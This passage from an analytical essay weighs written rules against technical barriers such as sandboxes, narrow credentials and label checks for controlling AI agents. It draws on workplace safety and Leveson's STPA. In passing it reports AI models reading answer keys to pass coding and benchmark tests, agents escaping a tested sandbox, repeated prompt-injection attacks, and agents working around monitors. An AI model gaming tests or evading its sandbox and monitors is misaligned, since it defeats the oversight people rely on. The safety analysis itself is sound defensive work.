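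A rule, like training, can "shape only what the agent tends to do", as Anthropic puts it. A rule that makes the agent less inclined to delete things may seem to reduce the hazard at its source, as the best workplace measures do, but the agent can still delete them.

### Unreliable in different ways

Agents don't get tired, so much of the argument for machine guards, which is that workers' vigilance fades over a shift, doesn't apply to them. But agents can break a rule for other reasons, such as a summary that leaves it out or a task that seems to require breaking it. The case for guards still holds because agents, like workers, follow the rule most of the time but not always.

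Attackers make the agent's position worse than the worker's. A tired worker slips at an unpredictable moment, but an attacker can choose when to try to make an agent slip, and can try again if the first attempt fails. In the tests of Opus 4.7, attacks were far more successful when they were repeated. Anthropic also warns that injected text that reaches an agent's stored memory or its CLAUDE.md file will load again every time the agent starts.

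The best argument against the comparison is that people can measure an agent's compliance. A company can fairly cheaply put an agent through the same task 10,000 times, change the wording of a rule and repeat the test, which no employer can do with a carpenter and a sign. Most workplace rules never get a proper test, so a well-tested rule for an agent could be far more dependable than any sign.

The measurement covers only the situations that somebody thought to include, and it can go out of date. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One danger they identify is that a change of model alters the agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitoring is still set up for the old model. A company's compliance figures would also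 be out of date after such a change.

### How reliable an agent would have to be

A little algebra shows what it would take for a rule to beat a barrier. Suppose that an agent with no rule attempts the forbidden action in a share *t* of tempting jobs, and that a rule reduces this to *r*. Suppose also that the barrier fails to block a share *q* of attempts. The rule alone lets through *r*, and the barrier alone lets through *t* × *q*. The rule is better when

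*r* < *t* × *q*.

In the customer-table example, *t* was 30% and *q* was 1%, so the rule would have to keep attempts below 0.3% of tempting jobs, whereas the example assumed 2%. To be reasonably confident of a rate below 0.3%, the company would need about 1,200 test runs in tempting situations without a violation, which is quite feasible. If the company had tested the credential, so that *q* was 0.1%, the rule would have to keep attempts below 0.03%, and the company would need about 12,000 clean runs.

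Good training usually lowers *t* along with *r*, so a better-behaved agent doesn't reverse the ranking by itself. If a new model attempted the deletion in only 1% of tempting jobs without any rule, the barrier alone would let it through in 0.01% of them, and the rule would have to bring the rate below that. The rule ranks higher only if it reduces deletions by a larger factor than the barrier does.

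Alternatively, an agent could follow the rule so reliably that the barrier isn't worth its cost. In the example, each deletion cost an average of $68,000 with a nightly backup, and there were 20 tempting jobs a year. If setting up the narrow credential takes a developer an hour and costs $100, it pays for itself within a year as long as the agent breaks the rule in at least about one in 13,600 tempting jobs. Showing that the rate is lower than that would take some 50,000 test runs without a violation, which would probably cost more than $100.

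A rule has to work even better when an agent reads text from outsiders. If an attacker could make an agent with no rule attempt the deletion every time, the rule would have to keep attempts below 1%. Opus 5, the best performer in Anthropic's newer comparison, let attackers succeed 2% of the time within 15 tries. Those tests covered many kinds of attack rather than this one rule, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that rules for an agent that reads email or web pages aren't close to reversing the ranking.

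The acceptable failure rate may also keep falling if companies respond to more reliable agents by trusting them with more. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It also says that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage one failure could do has grown with the models' abilities and access.

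A reversal is therefore possible, but only if the agent reads nothing that outsiders can write, the tests resemble the real work, the model stays the same, and the barrier is badly maintained or expensive. Even then, the company would need a reason not to use both kinds of control.

### Barriers against a capable agent

The third premise is that barriers don't depend on the agent's behaviour. This is true of a saw guard, but a capable agent might look for gaps in its barriers. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Claude models have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and have worked out which benchmark they were taking so that they could decrypt its answer key. In the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents used flaws that nobody knew about to get through a sandbox that OpenAI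 had tested.

The *q* in the formula therefore depends on the model as well as the barrier. A sandbox that stops nearly every attempt by one model may stop fewer by the next.

Workers also look for gaps in guards, and the German surveys suggest that they find plenty. Their motive is similar to an agent's, since in both cases the barrier gets in the way of finishing a job. But a worker who opens a guard risks injuring his hand, which gives him some reason to stop, and a supervisor walking past can often see what he has done. An agent faces no such risk, and it can try hundreds of variations in the time a worker would need to try one.

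This objection weakens the case for barriers without strengthening the case for rules, because a written rule won't stop a model that is willing and able to break out of a sandbox. An agent only has to attempt the deletion to delete a table protected by a written rule, but with a barrier in place it also has to find a flaw and be able to exploit it.

A barrier can also make people pay less attention to the agent behind it. Anthropic supplies a ready-made container so that Claude Code can run unattended, without asking for approval at each step. This is sensible as long as the container works, but nobody is watching the agent if the container fails.

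A barrier's effectiveness depends on what the agent is able to do, even though it doesn't depend on what the agent wants to do, so barriers need new tests whenever the agent's abilities change. Carlucci and colleagues list safeguards that don't match the model's actual capabilities as a hazard. They propose detecting the mismatch and then either strengthening the safeguards or restricting the model to work that the existing ones can handle.

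Elimination suffers least from this problem, because an agent can't delete or leak data that the company no longer holds, however capable it is. The advantage of eliminating a hazard over fencing it off should therefore grow as agents improve. Anthropic applied something like elimination to a whole model in April 2026, when it decided not to ship Claude Mythos Preview because the model could do too much damage.

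### Harms in the agent's own work

A machine guard works by keeping the worker's hand away from the blade. When an agent writes advice, reports or emails, the same text that makes it useful can also cause harm. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, no barrier has failed, because the company intended the agent's answers to reach customers.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees, but the agent's email to colleagues discloses the appointment. The agent makes this disclosure while doing its intended job with only the intended tools.

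They think that a barrier can prevent some harms of this kind. Each piece of data would carry a label, such as "private", and a program outside the agent would check the labels before every tool call. The program would do one of four things:

- **Block** the action, such as an email containing details that are private to someone other than the recipient.
- **Require** an action, such as one email to each attendee after every change to an event.
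- **Allow** an action without asking, such as the first of those emails.
- **Ask the user**, for example when an email might need to include private information.

Requiring an action is an interesting addition, because most barriers can only forbid. A saw guard can't make anyone sweep the floor.

The results are preliminary. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the system and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a certain length. The program quickly found a leak without the label rules but found none with them, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the people involved. The team hadn't yet built the part that would check a real agent's tool calls. The method also relies on correct labels, many of which the tools' suppliers would have to provide.

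Even perfect labels wouldn't show whether a sentence is true. If the agent told a colleague that a meeting had moved to four o'clock when it had moved to three, it would break no rule about private data. A report can also mislead even if every figure in it comes from a permitted source. Rules that require judgement, such as being careful with upset customers, can't be turned into barriers either.

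For these harms, a company must either keep the task away from agents or use safeguards that rely on judgement. The obvious safeguard is to have a person check the work, but the agent can influence that check. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a reviewer usually receives the agent's code together with its explanation, and then tends to confirm what the agent says it meant to do instead of judging the code independently. They expect this to affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. They inferred the problem from how the work is organised and didn't observe it, but it seems likely. It might help if reviewers read the code before the explanation, much as auto mode's filter works without seeing the agent's reasons.

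Workplaces have harms like this too. No physical guard can prevent a doctor from giving bad advice, so hospitals depend on training and second opinions. The hierarchy is still correct in such cases, but it is much less useful when no engineering control is available. This limits it more for agents than for carpenters, because writing is a large part of what agents do.

### Copies that fail together

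The 100 carpenters in a workshop misread signs in different ways. When a company runs 100 copies of one model, however, a rule whose wording confuses one copy in a certain situation will probably confuse every other copy that meets that situation.

This matters most when copies check each other. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of tempting jobs, and a second copy reviewing its work misses one violation in ten. If the misses were independent of the violations, 0.2% of tempting jobs would end in an undetected violation. But if half of the violations come from wording that both copies misread in the same way, the reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the rest. Then 1.1% of tempting jobs end in an undetected violation, more than five times as many.

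Human safeguards can also weaken together. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, one set of policies determines the agent's prompt and sandbox, the standard for reviewing code and the threshold for alerts. Over several months, staff grant more exceptions and remove alerts that never seem to reveal a problem, while reviewers get more code but no more time to read it. Each change is reasonable, but they all result from the same pressures and reduce safety. A problem that several layers would once have caught can then get past all of them.

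### The view from systems safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, offers a more basic challenge to any ranking of single safeguards. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she proposed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of why accidents happen that includes social and organisational causes and tries to explain accidents instead of assigning blame.

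Traditional safety engineering assumes that an accident begins when a part fails, and that one failure causes another until somebody gets hurt. The usual remedies are stronger parts and barriers between one failure and the next. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson accepts that parts still fail but argues that many modern accidents happen while every part works as designed. Her model, STAMP, therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe while it stays within constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and an accident happens when nothing keeps it within them.

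The basic unit of the model is a loop in which a controller, either a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions based on its estimate of the state of the process. In the customer-table example, the controller might be an on-call engineer and the process might be the agent. The engineer would get feedback from the agent's logs, and one available action would be to revoke the agent's key. Control can fail because the logs arrive late, the engineer misreads them, or the revocation doesn't take effect.

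Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets in the reactor, which everybody had believed was impossible, and the reaction produced gas. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices.

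According to Leveson, none of the protective devices failed before the reactor burst, and the outlet closed as designed. Earlier tests had shown that the liquid and the catalyst didn't react, but nobody repeated those tests after the catalyst's composition changed. A company takes a similar risk if it upgrades its agent's model and keeps the old sandbox without testing it again.

Leveson's point isn't about the hierarchy of controls, but it is a reason to be wary of such a hierarchy. The relief devices and the automatic outlet would all count as engineering controls, so an inspector who graded each by its level would have rated the plant highly. The leak from Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own address followed the same pattern.

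STAMP also conflicts with the arithmetic of the worked example. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, say that multiplying failure probabilities makes sense only for events that follow a statistical pattern, and that software and people don't. Agents are partly an exception, because a model picks its words with some randomness and so has a failure rate in any fixed situation. But nobody knows how often each situation will arise, so the 1% figure for tempting jobs is much less reliable than the 2% violation rate, which a company could measure in tests.

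### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method that engineers use to apply STAMP before an accident happens. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control loops, including managers as well as machines.
3. For each control action, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

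The third step looks at four ways in which an action can go wrong. Applied to revoking the agent's key, it might give the following:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The agent starts deleting records and no one revokes the key |
| Someone takes it when it causes harm | Staff revoke the key halfway through a merge and leave half-combined records |
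| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff revoke the key after the table has gone |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A renewal program issues a new key an hour later |

The hierarchy of controls would classify a revoked key as an engineering control but provide little more information about it. Each row of the table describes a way the company could lose data despite having that control.

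Leveson and Thomas also apply STPA to ordinary workplaces. One example is lockout, in which a worker shuts off a machine's power, locks the switch and keeps the key during repairs. A United Auto Workers study attributed 83 of 414 deaths among the union's members between 1973 and 1995 to inadequate lockout procedures, even though lockout looks like an excellent barrier. The lock protects the worker only if what he believes about the machine is correct. He may, for example, lock the wrong switch or think that a colleague has already cut the power.

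Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI systems. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that an AI system can be both a controller and the thing being controlled. For example, an agent may manage a database while an engineer manages the agent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that carries out safety analysis. The hazards found in that study include an unlogged call to the model, a set of rules that changes between runs, and a report emailed with known errors still in it.

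Carlucci and colleagues found two problems that affect barriers. The first is that a correct command to shut down an agent can arrive after the damage, because staff need permission to give it or the warning sat in a queue. One delay they examined, between an agent's action and its review, was 30 minutes, while the agent at PocketOS needed nine seconds to do its damage. The second is that public documents describe sandboxes, access controls and lists of permitted commands without naming anyone who keeps the underlying policies up to date. A company may well have such a person and not say so, but if nobody maintains a sandbox's policy, exceptions to it will slowly accumulate.

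These findings come from published documents, and Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that the problems occur in practice. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios.

### What each approach misses

The evidence that STPA works better than older methods is weaker than STPA's supporters have sometimes implied. The 2018 handbook says that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found, and many more. Leveson is more careful when comparing STPA with HAZOP, a method common in the chemical industry that looks for deviations from normal operation. She says that very few scientific comparisons exist and that the published ones have weaknesses.

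The comparison she considers best involved a fertiliser plant. A HAZOP team produced 436 recommendations but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire found the flaw with fewer than half as many people and in less than half the time. The result is impressive, but it comes from one plant. HAZOP also finds hazards rather than ranking remedies, and the study did not compare STPA with the hierarchy of controls.

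STPA is good at finding problems between safeguards, such as late feedback, conflicting commands and a policy that nobody owns. The hierarchy of controls covers one hazard and one control at a time, so it misses most of these problems. But once a team has a list of dangerous scenarios, it can use the hierarchy to choose between kinds of remedy, which STPA doesn't rank. Carlucci and colleagues also chose not to rank their hazards, because they lacked the data to estimate how likely or severe each one was.

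Another case in the handbook shows how the hierarchy can help at that point. An aircraft factory was introducing large automated vehicles with scanners that were supposed to stop them before they hit anyone. Workers elsewhere in the company had already bypassed such scanners when malfunctions threatened the schedule, and the next driver might not know that they were off. The STPA team discussed adding a light or sound to warn that the scanners were off, and having the motors stop the vehicle when they met unexpected resistance. STPA produced both ideas. Under the hierarchy, the factory should consider the motors first, because a warning protects only the people who notice it.

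The effort required is also different. The factory's analysis took a team new to the method about 300 hours. Anyone can consider in a minute or so whether a read-only key could replace a written rule. A 300-hour analysis would be far too long for a single agent that corrects addresses, but an AI developer has good reason to spend that time if its agents can change the developer's own code and security systems.

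STPA also has gaps when applied to AI agents. Barrett and colleagues studied a simple loop and left out systems with several agents, and they consider it an open question whether their framework would suit AI far more capable than today's. Leveson says that STPA covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents. But FRAM, the method Carlucci and colleagues used to find gradual weakening, assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it wouldn't account for an agent that deliberately works around its monitors.

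Doshi and colleagues combine the two approaches in the calendar example. They use STPA to discover that an email about a meeting could reveal a medical appointment, then use a program that the agent can't overrule to prevent the disclosure. *AI-GRACE* likewise recommends enforcing serious prohibitions independently of the agent's interpretation wherever feasible. It also recommends that teams record who owns each control, what it depends on, what happens when it fails and what evidence shows that it works. For the read-only key, this record would take up no more than half a page, and writing it might reveal that nobody is responsible for the key.
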